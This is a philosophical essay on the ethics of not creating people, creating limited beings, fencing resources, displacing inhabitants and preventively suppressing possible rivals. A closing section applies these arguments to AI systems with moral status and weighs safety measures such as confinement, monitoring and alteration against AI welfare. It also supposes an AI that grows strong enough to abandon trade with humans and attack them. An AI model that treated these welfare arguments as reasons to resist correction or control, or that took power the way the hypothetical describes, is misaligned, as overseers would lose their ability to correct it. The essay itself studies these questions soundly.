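A factory owner who releases a chemical into other people's air does something to them, even if each of them faces only a tiny risk. Lower on the ladder of conduct, it is often unclear whether an agent does anything to anyone. Settlers who decide not to found a new people leave nobody worse off. Settlers who fence off a spring may never have met the people who will want its water. Yet most of the answers so far depend on whether an agent harms others or only declines to help them.

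### Declining to create

Suppose the settlers could found a happy people on the far shore but decide not to. On the person-affecting view, which Derek Parfit summed up as "what is bad must be bad for someone", they do nothing wrong, because nobody exists for whom the decision is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Jan Narveson's version, that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

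If this is right, the settlers don't need a prerogative to decline, because a people who never exist have no interests for the settlers to rank below their own. The settlers may decline for a trivial reason or for none.

Hardly anyone is neutral about creating miserable people, however. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, discusses what is often called the procreation asymmetry. Most people accept that we have a reason not to create a person whose life would contain more bad than good, but that we have no reason to create a person just because her life would be worth living. McMahan finds it very hard to justify both claims together. Nobody misses out if the settlers decline to create a happy people, just as nobody is spared if they decline to create a miserable one. A strict person-affecting view implies that neither decision matters apart from its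 effects on others, and McMahan thinks no view with that implication can be correct.

A further problem is that every ordinary life contains some suffering. If suffering counted against creating someone and happiness did not count at all, parents could justify having a child only by the benefits to other people. To avoid this, a defender of the asymmetry has to say that the happiness in a life can cancel out the suffering in it but can never be a reason to create that life. McMahan considers this ad hoc.

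Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to supply a rationale by arguing that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He compares these reasons to those involved in promising. Someone who makes a promise ought to keep it, but nobody has to make promises in order to keep them. Similarly, the settlers would owe a decent life to any people they founded, but would not owe it to anyone to found them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise this account but consider it more plausible than its predecessors.

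On an impartial view that adds up everyone's well-being, failing to create a happy person is a loss. McMahan gives a simple argument for this conclusion. If we have a reason not to create someone because her life would be bad for her, we should have an equally strong reason to create someone because her life would be good for her. But he thinks the implications are unacceptable. People would sometimes have to create a happy person rather than save existing people from a slightly smaller loss. Not creating a happy person might even be worse, in impersonal terms, than killing one, because a whole life usually contains more good than the remainder of a life.

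Here the prerogative has to do all the work. Suppose that founding the new people would cost the settlers 1,000 units of well-being and produce lives worth 100,000. They may decline only if they can give their own interests at least 100 times their impartial weight. If the new people would have descendants whose lives brought the total to 10 million, the settlers would need a multiplier of 10,000. (Scheffler's formula does not deliver this result as he wrote it, because it counts losses, and people who never exist lose nothing. A defender of the impartial view would have to count the missing good as if it were a loss.)

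McMahan also considers a compromise, the Weak Asymmetry, based on the common view that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. It holds that we have some reason to create happy people, but a stronger reason not to create miserable people. If the settlers could discount the new people's happiness to a tenth, they would need a multiplier of only 10 in the original example. But the problem remains, because creating enough happy people would still matter more than saving an existing person's life.

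Even on the impartial view, settlers who decline to create a people only fail to benefit them. They violate no one's rights, so a prerogative that does not extend to doing harm would still permit their decision if it were strong enough. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) note in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that someone who rejects prerogatives and wants only to maximise happiness might have to accept the destruction of humanity to make room for a network of machines that feel intense pleasure.

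### Creating beings with limits

An agent acting in her own interest may want to create beings who will be useful to her, perhaps because they are obedient or will die before becoming a burden. If she was free to create nobody, it may seem that they cannot complain about the terms on which she created them.

The non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous, gives this thought some support. Who a person is seems to depend on which egg and sperm she came from, so almost any change in when or how her parents conceived a child would have produced someone else. Gregory Kavka imagines a wealthy man who pays a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over to him at birth as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused the contract, they would have had a different child or none, so the contract does not make this child worse off. If an act can be wrong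 only by being worse for someone, the couple have done nothing wrong, yet almost everyone thinks they have.

David Boonin accepts that choices of this kind are not wrong. He suggests that people condemn them because a person who is badly off has usually been harmed by someone, and people carry this association over to a case where it doesn't hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who clearly distinguish being badly off from being harmed by someone still condemn these choices.

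On an impartial view, the couple act wrongly if they could instead have had a happier, free child. But their wrong is then a failure to do the most good, which is the sort of failure a prerogative can excuse. If a free child's life would have been better by 1,000 units and the payment was worth 10 units to the couple, a multiplier of 100 would let them take the money. If they would otherwise have had no child, an impartial view might even favour the contract. The impartial view seems to leave out what the couple have done to the child.

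Other philosophers say that the couple violate the child's right not to be a slave. James Woodward defends this kind of account with the case of a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but it still violates Smith's right. One objection is that a person who is glad to be alive may in effect waive the right. Another is that an enslaved couple who cannot escape would violate the same right by having a child, yet it is doubtful that they would act wrongly. Hallie Liberto's account, based on exploitation, handles this second case better. Unlike the couple in Kavka's example, who take unfair advantage of their child for money, the enslaved parents take no advantage of their child.

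Harming someone also might not require making him worse off. Seana Shiffrin imagines someone who drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and hits the recipient on the head. The recipient may be better off overall, but the blow has still harmed him. Shiffrin (2012) argues in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* that accounts of harm as a worsening cannot explain why preventing harm usually matters more than providing benefits. McMahan accepts that creating someone can harm him without making him worse off, but he applies this to lives that are bad on the whole, and the slave child's life is not. On Elizabeth Harman's broader account, causing someone to be in pain or ill harms him even if he could not have existed otherwise. Critics ask which conditions count as harms, and whether her account would make every parent guilty of harming their children.

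If the rights-based or exploitation accounts are correct, being free not to create someone does not make one free to create him on whatever terms one likes. The payment might excuse the couple from having a happier child instead, but it could not justify enslaving this one unless their interests also counted against a constraint.

The non-identity problem also does not help justify limits that a creator imposes later. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a robot with human-level intelligence and feeling that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead and lets the robot die. He says it should be grateful for the time it had, because he would never have built it if he had expected to pay forever. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him to parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old son so they can buy a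 boat. In both cases, the victim already exists and would be better off if kept alive. The owner would have a better argument if the only robot he could build had parts bound to fail after two years. Schwitzgebel and Garza think creators owe their creations more than they owe strangers, because they are responsible for their creations' existence and characteristics.

A creator might instead make a being who enjoys serving. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, discusses Klara, the artificial companion in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, who wants above all to serve the girl she belongs to and would gladly die for her. Schwitzgebel concedes that classical utilitarians would probably approve of a world full of such contented servants, but he calls creating Klara an atrocity because her makers gave her a person's intelligence but not the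 ability to value herself as anyone's equal. Steve Petersen, by contrast, defends creating willing servants by comparing them to a human who happily washes dishes for a living. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing beings with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

It is unclear whether the non-identity problem arises for artificial beings. They have no genes, and in the blog post *Is It Wrong to Create an AI Agent*, benjaminhause asks whether a programmer who gave one a happy disposition instead of a sad one would be creating a different individual. If Klara's makers could have created the same Klara without her devotion, and she would have had a better life, then they made her worse off in the ordinary sense.

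### Taking resources

John Locke thought that people could come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where they left "enough, and as good" for others. A man who drinks from a river harms nobody if the river is still full. On a strict reading of this condition, known as the Lockean proviso, someone breaches it if others can no longer acquire similar things for themselves. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, adopts a weaker version, under which someone breaches it only if others are worse off because they can no longer use what he has taken. A latecomer who finds no land left to claim has no complaint if he can live as well by working and trading as he could have on open land. Someone who would otherwise breach the proviso may still take a thing if he compensates those who would lose by it.

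For example, an island's only spring yields 100 barrels of water a day. The settlers there need 60, and they fence off the whole spring while nobody else lives on the island. Years later a ship sinks, and outsiders who need 30 barrels a day come ashore.

The fence made nobody worse off when the settlers built it. But Nozick holds that property rights remain subject to the proviso after people acquire them. No one may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and the same is true if his water hole becomes the only one because the others dry up. If the spring had stayed open, the outsiders could have drawn their 30 barrels from the 40 that the settlers do not need. The settlers must therefore let them in or supply them in some other way. Nozick thinks the settlers' property right never extended to denying the outsiders water in these circumstances, so he does not regard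 this as an emergency that overrides the right.

Now suppose there was no spring, and the settlers drilled a deep well that the outsiders could not have drilled themselves. The outsiders would have had no water even if the settlers had never come. Nozick compares this to a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. He does not worsen anyone's position by taking the chemicals, since others can easily get more. Settlers who keep the well to themselves are refusing aid. They may still act wrongly if they can spare the water, but they can cite the burden of sharing it, as anyone else who declines to help can.

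Shutting the outsiders out of the spring is harder to classify. It looks like allowing harm, because the fence is already standing when they arrive and the settlers need only leave the gate closed. But the settlers built the fence, and, as in Kamm's point about draining the spring, the outsiders would have had the water without the settlers' help. Woollard's amendment about who owns a barrier does not settle the matter, because it concerns removing a barrier that protects someone, whereas the settlers have put up a barrier to something the outsiders need.

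The settlers might say that the outsiders were thirsty when they landed and are no worse off for finding the gate shut. Shiffrin discusses a similar difficulty in a case where someone stops a rescuer, Harry, from helping a person in need. The interference leaves that person in the same condition as before, so an account that compares his condition before and after it has trouble explaining how it harmed him. The outsiders' complaint also depends on what would have happened without the fence.

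Finally, suppose that the outsiders were already drinking from the spring when the settlers fenced it off. They had planted gardens around it, and might have settled elsewhere if they had known they would lose it. The fence takes away something they have, and even someone who thinks the settlers may turn latecomers away would find it hard to call this a refusal of aid. In each version, the outsiders die if the settlers shut them out.

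| Situation | Water the outsiders would have had without the settlers | Shutting them out |
|---|---|---|
| The settlers drilled a well that the outsiders could not have drilled | None | Refusing aid |
| The settlers fenced off the spring before the outsiders came | 30 barrels a day from their arrival | Closer to doing harm |
| The settlers fence off the spring while the outsiders are using it | 30 barrels a day, as before | Doing harm |

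The proviso gives less guidance when there is too little water for everyone. In a dry year the spring yields only 70 barrels. If the two groups split an open spring evenly, each would get 35, enough for the outsiders. If the settlers drank first, they would leave only 10. Nozick's baseline does not specify which of these to assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* adds that he sometimes compares whole systems, asking whether private property leaves anyone worse off than common use would. The settlers could then argue that the outsiders benefit from private property in general, even if this fence hurts them. According to the encyclopedia, that comparison is out of place in a theory like Nozick's, which judges individual acts.

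In a dry year the settlers also have a better case for favouring themselves. Nozick mentions Hastings Rashdall's example of a man who reaches the only water in a desert several miles ahead of other travellers and claims all of it. If he drank only what he needed to survive, he would resemble the woman who reaches an unowned drug first, but his life does not depend on the rest. Likewise, the settlers' survival may justify keeping 60 barrels when the spring is low, but not keeping the 40 they have to spare in an ordinary year.

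The non-identity problem arises here too. In Parfit's depletion case, a community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The policy also affects who has children and when, so the people who live in the worse times would never have existed if the community had conserved more. If the settlers drained the spring over two centuries, we would apply Nozick's test by comparing how the thirsty people of the future fare with how they would have fared had the settlers left the spring alone. If those people would never have existed otherwise, the proviso does not seem to protect them.

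### Displacing those already there

To take the far shore from people who live on it, the settlers have to do something to those people, such as dragging them away, threatening them or pulling down their houses. Even if nobody has a clear title to the shore, these outsiders still have a complaint, because they have a right not to be dragged off it and they made the houses and gardens that the settlers would destroy. They may also depend on neighbours, and on knowledge of the local soil and tides that would be useless elsewhere.

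The settlers might offer the outsiders better land inland and claim that the move does them no harm. Nozick's compensation clause does not support this claim, because it concerns taking things that nobody owns. Shiffrin's work suggests why a benefit may not make up for the harm. She thinks a doctor may sometimes injure an unconscious patient to save him from a greater harm, but not to give him a benefit he can do without. Even if the patient were glad of the benefit afterwards, he could fairly demand compensation for the injury. The settlers could therefore carry the outsiders away from an erupting volcano, but they could not move them to richer soil without their agreement. The case against the settlers is stronger than the case against a doctor who injures a patient to benefit him, because the settlers want the shore for themselves and offer the new land only as compensation.

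If the settlers took the shore, they would owe the outsiders as much compensation as they could provide, and giving them nothing would be a further wrong. But people who have a right to refuse an offer keep that right when the offer is generous. Many people do accept that governments often take land for roads and railways and pay the owners, but those owners usually belong to the community that benefits, and the government claims to serve the general good. Settlers who displace outsiders for their own sake cannot claim that the outsiders share the benefit or that the general good is served. Nor could they excuse themselves by pointing out that another fleet was about to clear the shore anyway, just as the SS officer Franz could not defend torturing his prisoner by saying that his colleague would have done it.

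Immanuel Kant considered the reverse situation, in which a stranger arrives where others already live. In a passage of *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that Ganesh quotes in *Wirtbarkeit*, Kant writes that the inhabitants may turn the stranger away "if this can be done without destroying him". As long as he behaves peaceably, they may not treat him as an enemy just for arriving. Kant insists that this is a matter of right, not philanthropy. Nozick reaches a similar conclusion about property, holding that the owner of the only island in an area may not order a castaway to leave.

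On Kant's rule, the inhabitants may send away a sound ship with food aboard and another harbour nearby, but not one that is sinking. How far the rule extends depends on what counts as destroying someone. Kant's word, *Untergang*, can mean death or, more broadly, ruin. If it means only death, the inhabitants could turn away a family who would survive but lose everything they had.

The rule as quoted makes no exception for inhabitants who are in danger themselves. Suppose the island has only enough food to keep its present population alive. The inhabitants' own survival then seems a good reason to refuse aid to people on a sinking ship. But pushing castaways who have already landed back into the sea is killing them, and on most of the views discussed earlier, the inhabitants' survival would not be enough to justify that.

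Kant gave strangers a right to visit but no right to settle. *Kant’s Anti-Colonialism Based on the Limited Scope of the Individual Right* argues that this restriction provides a strong case against colonialism, even though Kant ranked some peoples below others, which is now plainly objectionable. The right that protects a castaway on a foreign shore therefore does not allow his countrymen to follow him and take over the land.

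Turning someone away usually returns him to the position he was in before he came, so it can be permissible when that position is tolerable. Displacing someone takes away the position she already has, so it can wrong her even if she survives and prospers elsewhere. Turning people away can become displacing them if they have stayed long enough. Castaways who stay for a winter are still guests, and the inhabitants may ask them to leave when a ship arrives. If the inhabitants let them clear fields and raise children there for thirty years, sending them away would be much more like displacing them, even though they had no right to settle at first. There is no exact date when this changes. Beings the settlers had created on the shore would never have been guests, because they would have no earlier home to go back to.

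## Suppressing those who might become rivals

Suppose the settlers leave the far shore to the outsiders, who then begin to build boats. None of the outsiders has thought of attacking anyone, but the settlers fear that some eventually will, so they cross over at night and burn the boats.

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan distinguishes defence against an attack in progress from pre-emptive defence, which stops an imminent attack, and preventive defence, which averts one that may come later. A country that bombs an army massing at its border acts pre-emptively. Preventive defence is broad enough to include killing an enemy who has already written out his plans to attack next month. The settlers have less evidence of a future attack, since the outsiders have no plans. From here on, "preventive harm" means harm that someone inflicts on others before any of them has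 planned an attack.

The outsiders might be rivals but not attackers, using their boats only to catch fish that the settlers wanted. This would make the settlers poorer without violating their rights. McMahan thinks that only an unjust threat could justify preventive war. Luban (2016, the Russian version of a 2004 article) likewise excludes threats to a country's interest in a higher standard of living as grounds for such a war. Settlers who burned the boats to protect their share of the fishing would be in the same position as Sophie, who poisoned her rival before the audition. They would have a better case if they feared for their lives.

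### Four ways to prevent a rival

The settlers could have kept the far shore free of rivals by never founding a people there. They could also have founded a people with a built-in limit, such as a terror of open water. If the people already exist, the settlers can restrict them by burning their boats, or kill them.

Declining to create anyone leaves nobody with a complaint. If beings are created with a limit, whether this wrongs them depends partly on whether they could have existed without it. But restricting or killing beings who already exist harms them.

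Unlike killing, restriction is usually reversible. If the outsiders turn out to be peaceful, the settlers can help them rebuild their boats. Being able to reverse course matters a great deal when the settlers are acting on a guess.

### Whether a person can be liable for what he may later do

McMahan observes that all defence is in a sense preventive, since nobody can defend himself against harm that has already happened. He considers the view that an attack in progress matters only as evidence that harm will follow. Even that evidence is imperfect, because an attacker may be incompetent, lose his nerve or collapse from a kidney stone.

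In McMahan's Paralysis Case, a man has an illness that will temporarily paralyse him, starting in about a week. An enemy threatens to kill him in hospital and has worked out the details in a diary. The enemy convinces the police that the man is delusional, and no other hospital can keep the man alive. McMahan thinks the man is permitted to kill his enemy now, although the attack is at least a week away.

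But the enemy, unlike the outsiders, has done something. McMahan compares him with a five-year-old boy who has a rare combination of genes. More than 99 per cent of people with these genes become serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. The boy is more likely to kill than many people who have already attacked someone, yet McMahan does not think he is liable to anything. If we may lock him up, it is because the need to protect others overrides a right that he still has.

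On this view, liability depends on what a person has done, so a prediction of what they will do is not enough. It is hard to say how little a person can do and still become liable. Alexander, in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, thinks that forming a culpable intention is enough. In one of his examples, Dinah is picnicking on a cliff when she finds a detonator that someone else has left behind. She sees an enemy in the valley below and decides to blow a boulder down on him. Alexander thinks she becomes liable to preventive force as soon as she decides, before she has moved.

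Someone who has not yet decided to kill is harder to judge. Alexander imagines a jealous man who keeps a gun in his office and has often said that he would kill any man who slept with his wife. A voicemail confessing an affair is waiting for him there. His wife's lover, who is in a wheelchair, sees the husband about to go in and knows he will have little chance of stopping him afterwards. Alexander calls the husband an anticipated culpable aggressor. If the husband isn't truly culpable until he forms the intention, Alexander thinks we should treat him as innocent. In that case, the lover may be excused for killing him or have an agent-relative permission to do so, but neither would apply to a passer-by who killed him to save the lover.

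McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, extends liability a little further. He thinks that even deliberating about a murder is blameworthy and can raise the intended victim's risk, say from nearly nothing to 10 per cent, and that an innocent person should not have to bear this risk for the deliberator's sake. He also argues that even peacetime soldiers who know nothing of their government's plans for an unjust war can be liable to preventive attack, if they chose to join the army and would probably obey an order to fight. He reasons that by joining, they took a foreseeable risk of becoming a threat.

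The outsiders can't be liable merely because they arguably took a similar risk by building boats that someone might foreseeably use in a raid. The settlers also have boats, so they would be liable too. Alexander raises a related objection to McMahan's claim that a careful driver is liable when her car skids towards a pedestrian. If the pedestrian carries a device that can blow up approaching cars, he imposes a risk on drivers just as they impose one on him. McMahan could answer that soldiers not only possess something dangerous but also commit themselves to obeying orders. The outsiders have made no such commitment, and their children have not chosen anything.

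McMahan also holds that liability comes from what people do rather than which group they belong to. Three outsiders who start planning a raid may become liable, but their neighbours do not become liable by living on the same shore. Most attempts to justify suppressing a whole people on grounds of liability therefore fail.

In *Danger* (2011), Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that a dangerous but responsible person can become liable to restrictions on his liberty, much as a culpable aggressor becomes liable to force. These restrictions would replace the criminal law that is now stretched to punish people who have not yet done anything culpable. If liability to restriction is easier to incur than liability to death, the settlers might be permitted to take the three plotters' boats before they could permissibly kill them, but this does not help to justify burning everyone else's boats.

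### Distant and improbable attacks

Someone who doubts that the settlers need to establish liability could cite Vallentyne's *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*. Vallentyne thinks a person may sometimes use force against someone who would violate her rights without being responsible for it. He sees no difference in principle between someone who is 90 per cent likely to attack in two minutes and someone equally likely to attack in two years. An improbable attack can also justify defence if it would do enough harm, because the justification depends on the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

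Vallentyne adds strict limits for targets who bear no responsibility. The defender must do no more harm than necessary. She also may not harm the target more than she would by choosing the option that minimises the sum of the expected harm to her and the harm to the target. Only options that don't infringe anyone else's rights count for this comparison.

Suppose that losing a life is a harm of 100 units and that an outsider has a 5 per cent chance of one day killing a particular settler. Her expected loss is 5 units. If burning his boat would harm him by 2 units and remove the danger, the total expected harm would fall from 5 to 2, so she may burn it. Locking him up for life would harm him by 60 units, which is far too much. If he were fully responsible for the danger, Vallentyne would raise the limit by the 5 units of harm he threatened, so she could impose up to 7, still far less than the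 100 units of harm in killing him.

The condition Vallentyne defends in detail counts only harm to the person who defends herself, so killing would hardly be permissible for a single settler unless the attack was almost certain. He thinks a more general version that also counts harm to others is plausible. On that version, a 5 per cent chance of killing 20 people is an expected loss of 100 units, as much as the outsider would lose if the settlers killed him.

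A further problem is what a 5 per cent chance means. Vallentyne uses objective probabilities, the chances that exist in the world whatever anyone knows about them. He accepts that if determinism is true, every such probability is zero or one. In that case, 5 outsiders in every 100 will attack and the other 95 pose no danger, so the 5 per cent figure reflects only the settlers' ignorance of who will attack. Vallentyne believes in a nearly absolute prohibition against harming innocent bystanders, and these 95 people are bystanders. His principle therefore permits the settlers to burn everyone's boats only if each outsider has some objective chance of attacking.

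Alexander instead judges whether a defender is culpable by what she believes, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. In another of his cases, two pairs of twins want to kill the same person. One pair is innocent, perhaps because someone has deceived them, while the other acts out of hatred. A third party sees two armed twins approaching and thinks they are equally likely to be either pair. To save one person, the third party may kill two murderers but not two innocent people. Alexander says he doesn't know how confident the third party must be that the twins are murderers before killing them. The settlers have even less reason to be confident, because 95 of the 100 outsiders will never attack anyone.

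### How many people suffer for each attack prevented

If the outsiders are not liable, the settlers could still argue that suppressing them is the lesser evil. Alexander thinks this argument permits a special operations team to kill a soldier who is walking to his shift at a missile silo. The soldier does not know that a dictator is about to order a nuclear strike, but he will certainly obey the order, and no one can stop him once he is inside. In this case, one death prevents an enormous harm that is almost certain to occur.

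The settlers are in a very different position. Suppose 5 of every 100 outsiders would each carry out a separate attack, and the settlers cannot tell which 5. If the settlers burn all the boats, they prevent 5 attacks and harm 95 people who would never have attacked, or 19 for each attack prevented. The 5 future attackers have done nothing yet either, so the settlers harm 20 nonliable people for each attack they prevent.

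Burning someone's boat does a fiftieth as much harm as killing them, so burning 20 people's boats does two-fifths as much harm as killing one person. If the harm prevented must again be at least five times the harm done, only preventing an attack that would kill at least two settlers could justify this. The table uses the same calculation to show how the verdict changes for harsher measures and for a less dangerous group.

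| Measure | Cost to each outsider | Deaths per attack needed to justify it, if 5 in 100 would attack | If 1 in 100 would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning boats | 1/50 of a life | 2 | 10 |
| Confinement for life | 3/5 of a life | 60 | 300 |
| Killing | 1 life | 100 | 500 |

The example shows that a danger serious enough to justify burning boats may be far too small to justify confining or killing their owners. Its numbers are invented, though, and many philosophers would object to adding up small losses to different people and comparing the total with a death.

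Better information would help. Suppose a test correctly flags 80 per cent of future attackers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 outsiders, it would flag 40 of the 50 future attackers and 95 of the 950 others. If the settlers burned only those people's boats, about 2.4 people who would never have attacked would suffer for each attack prevented, instead of 19, but ten attacks would still take place.

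The settlers also have to subtract the attacks they could prevent by gentler means. If watchtowers on their own shore would stop four of the five attacks, burning the boats of 100 people would prevent only one more. That one attack would have to kill ten settlers, rather than two, to justify burning the boats.

A large enough threat outweighs all these considerations. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the outsiders will one day kill a million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, and the five-to-one rule would allow the settlers to kill up to 200 outsiders now. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is only ten lives, and they may kill no more than two. But nobody could say with confidence which probability was correct. McMahan thinks harms this speculative would have to be almost apocalyptic to justify a preventive war against people who are not liable, and he doubts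 that such wars are ever justified in practice.

Luban avoids part of the problem by judging a general rule rather than each case. He thinks a doctrine of preventive war must exclude threats whose seriousness does not depend on anything the target has deliberately done, because otherwise it would justify too many wars. Such a doctrine would not justify a war against a country just because its population was growing. The settlers could not appeal to it either, unless the outsiders had deliberately made themselves more dangerous than ordinary fishermen.

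### Quarantine

People do accept some restrictions on those who have done nothing wrong, such as isolating a traveller who may have caught a deadly infection. McMahan compares locking up the dangerous boy to a lifelong quarantine. He thinks it would wrong the boy even if it was permissible, and that the people who confined him would have to compensate him and go to great lengths to give him a normal and happy life. A convicted murderer would have no such claim. McMahan adds that killing the boy might be permissible if nothing else would work, but not just because it would be slightly more reliable than confining him.

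Settlers who burned the outsiders' boats for the same reason would have similar duties. They would at least have to replace the fish the outsiders could no longer catch, and perhaps run a ferry so that families could still visit relatives along the coast. If they refused to pay for any of this, it would be hard to believe that safety was their only motive.

A quarantine also ends when the incubation period is over or a test comes back negative. Alexander takes a similar view of innocent aggressors once they are restrained. If a person was acting on a mistake, we should correct the mistake and let him go. If he was acting under duress, we should remove its source. If he is mentally ill, we may detain him only until he recovers or is no longer dangerous. The settlers would need a comparable way for an outsider to show that he was safe. If they demanded proof that neither he nor his descendants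 would ever attack, no one could provide it, and the restriction would last forever.

Another difference is that people who live under quarantine laws usually benefit from them. A traveller isolated this year is protected by someone else's isolation next year. The outsiders gain nothing from the settlers' safety, unless the settlers would also accept restrictions whenever they were the more dangerous group. This makes compensation more important, since the outsiders would get nothing else in return for what they lost.

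### A permission that both sides would have

Finally, the settlers might appeal to an agent-relative permission like the one Quong gives Ruth. If she may kill an innocent threat to save her own life, perhaps settlers may do something milder to innocent people who might kill them later. But Tom, the innocent threat, is already falling on Ruth, whereas most of the outsiders will never threaten anyone, so they are more like bystanders.

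Even a generous permission to favour oneself would not justify doing much harm to a potential rival. Suppose a settler may count her own life as ten of other people's, and may harm someone only to prevent five times as much harm. A 5 per cent risk of her death then counts as half a life, so she may impose a loss of up to a tenth of a life on the person who poses the risk. This would allow her to burn his boat but not to lock him up. To kill him, she would have to face at least a 50 per cent chance that he would kill her.

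If this permission exists, the outsiders have it too. In *Self-Defense and Imminence*, Steinhoff (2015) sharply distinguishes self-defence against an ongoing or imminent attack from force against people who may attack later. He calls the second kind "justifying defensive emergency", a term from German law. He thinks such force is sometimes justified, but under tighter limits. He also thinks that its targets, unlike culpable attackers, may fight back if the force is lethal or extremely harmful. So if the settlers came to kill the outsiders, the outsiders could resist them, even if the settlers were justified.

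Suppression may bring about the attacks it was meant to prevent. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, develops this objection from Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear deterrence. Suppose two rival countries both accept a rule against striking first. Each has little reason to fear the other, and so little reason to attack. If both abandon the rule, each has to worry that the other will strike first out of fear. That worry gives each a reason to strike first, which makes the other's fear more reasonable.

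So the settlers cannot treat the figure of 5 attackers in 100 as fixed. If burning the boats stops four attacks in five but raises the number of people who want to attack from 5 in 100 to 25, the settlers will suffer as many attacks as before and will also have harmed everyone on the far shore.

Shue makes an exception for enemies he calls predatory, who will attack no matter what anyone else does. Threatening them makes them no more dangerous, because they already want to kill as many people as they can. But he warns that a policy of treating peaceful people as predators gives them a reason to behave like predators. The exception would help the settlers only if they knew which outsiders had fixed hostile aims, and they don't know this.

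### Artificial minds as possible rivals

People who build AI systems could face the same choice if some of those systems have moral status. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), in *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, point out that some safety measures, such as confining, deceiving, watching, altering or destroying AI systems, would raise serious moral questions if applied to humans. They conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong, and recommend looking for policies that serve both aims and preparing for the conflicts that remain.

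Bradley and Saad (2024) are more pessimistic in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and letting them become a threat. The most obvious solution is not to create such systems, but they suspect this may be unrealistic. Another option is to limit a system's aims when it is created, but Schwitzgebel's objection to designing persons who do not value themselves as anyone's equal applies to this too, even if the reason is safety rather than convenience.

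The arguments about liability give little support to restricting an AI system that has done nothing. If its makers gave it dangerous dispositions, it resembles the boy with the dangerous genes more than a soldier who chose to enlist. Unlike the settlers, its makers would also be responsible for the danger. That strengthens the case for compensation and might mean that the makers should accept some of the risk themselves. But if the danger were great enough, the argument from the lesser evil could still justify restricting the system, especially if the restriction were only a small burden on it.

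Salib and Goldstein (2024) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable or destroy the other. To protect humans, they propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides gain more from trading than from fighting. They think that protecting AI systems from needless harm, as many countries protect animals, would do little to prevent conflict.

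An example with invented numbers illustrates how this might work. Suppose peace without trade is worth 5 to each side, war is worth 2 to each, and attacking a side that stays peaceful is worth 8 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises the value of peace to 10, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Trade therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a situation like the one Shue describes, in which peace lasts only while each side trusts the other to keep it.

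That trust might be hard to sustain. Humans could take the rights back, and an AI system might use the wealth it had earned to become powerful enough to no longer need trade. If attacking became worth 12 to it, the original problem would return. The right to make contracts would also give little protection to a system that has moral status but nothing to sell, although the objections to suppressing that system would be just as strong.

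Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024) focuses more on the attitude people should take towards such minds. He recalls Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska and treated them as friends until one killed him. Carlsmith takes the danger of misplaced gentleness seriously, but he also worries that people who distrust every mind with different values will try to control everything themselves. In one essay, he discusses the imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips and argues that humans should not become a species that others would have reason to fear in the same way. He suggests that humans would differ from such a machine partly by respecting boundaries and being willing to live alongside those with different values.

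These norms permit people to resist an AI system that kills or steals, just as they permit the settlers to fight off a raid. They are less helpful when a system has done neither but might later become too strong to resist. Humans may lose their only chance to stop it if they wait for it to do something wrong, but if they act first, they inflict on a peaceful mind the same harm they feared from it.

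## Whether an agent may use a permission that belongs to someone else

Settlers who are afraid of the outsiders could pay the crew of a passing ship to burn the boats for them. If the settlers have an agent-relative permission to burn the boats, they have it because they themselves are in danger. The crew are not in danger, so they seem unable to rely on that permission. The same problem arises for a bodyguard, a hired soldier and an AI system that acts for its users.

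It would be odd, though, if people could favour themselves only when strong enough to act alone. Muñoz opens his dissertation with a question from John Taurek about B, who may keep his arm even if C dies as a result. Most people think a third party who has to choose between B's arm and C's life must save C, and Taurek asks why the third party may not make the choice that B could make.

### The bodyguard

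A bodyguard is alone in a boat. His client is drowning on one side and two strangers are drowning on the other, and he has time to reach only one side. If the client had the boat, she would be permitted to save herself rather than the strangers. May the bodyguard make the same choice on her behalf?

Many people would say that the bodyguard may save his client because protecting her is his job. But a promise to protect someone does not normally make wrong acts permissible. A man who promises to rob a bank, for example, has no duty to rob it. Perhaps the bodyguard's promise is important enough to outweigh the life of one extra stranger, but then he doesn't need to borrow his client's permission. Suppose instead that he is off duty and has promised her nothing, and she asks him to act for her. If he may save her now, he must have got the permission from her.

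### Bazargan-Forward's account of vesting

Bazargan-Forward (2018) argues in *Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy* that a person can vest a permission in someone else, her proxy, by enabling the proxy to act on it for her. The proxy may then do something that would otherwise be wrong.

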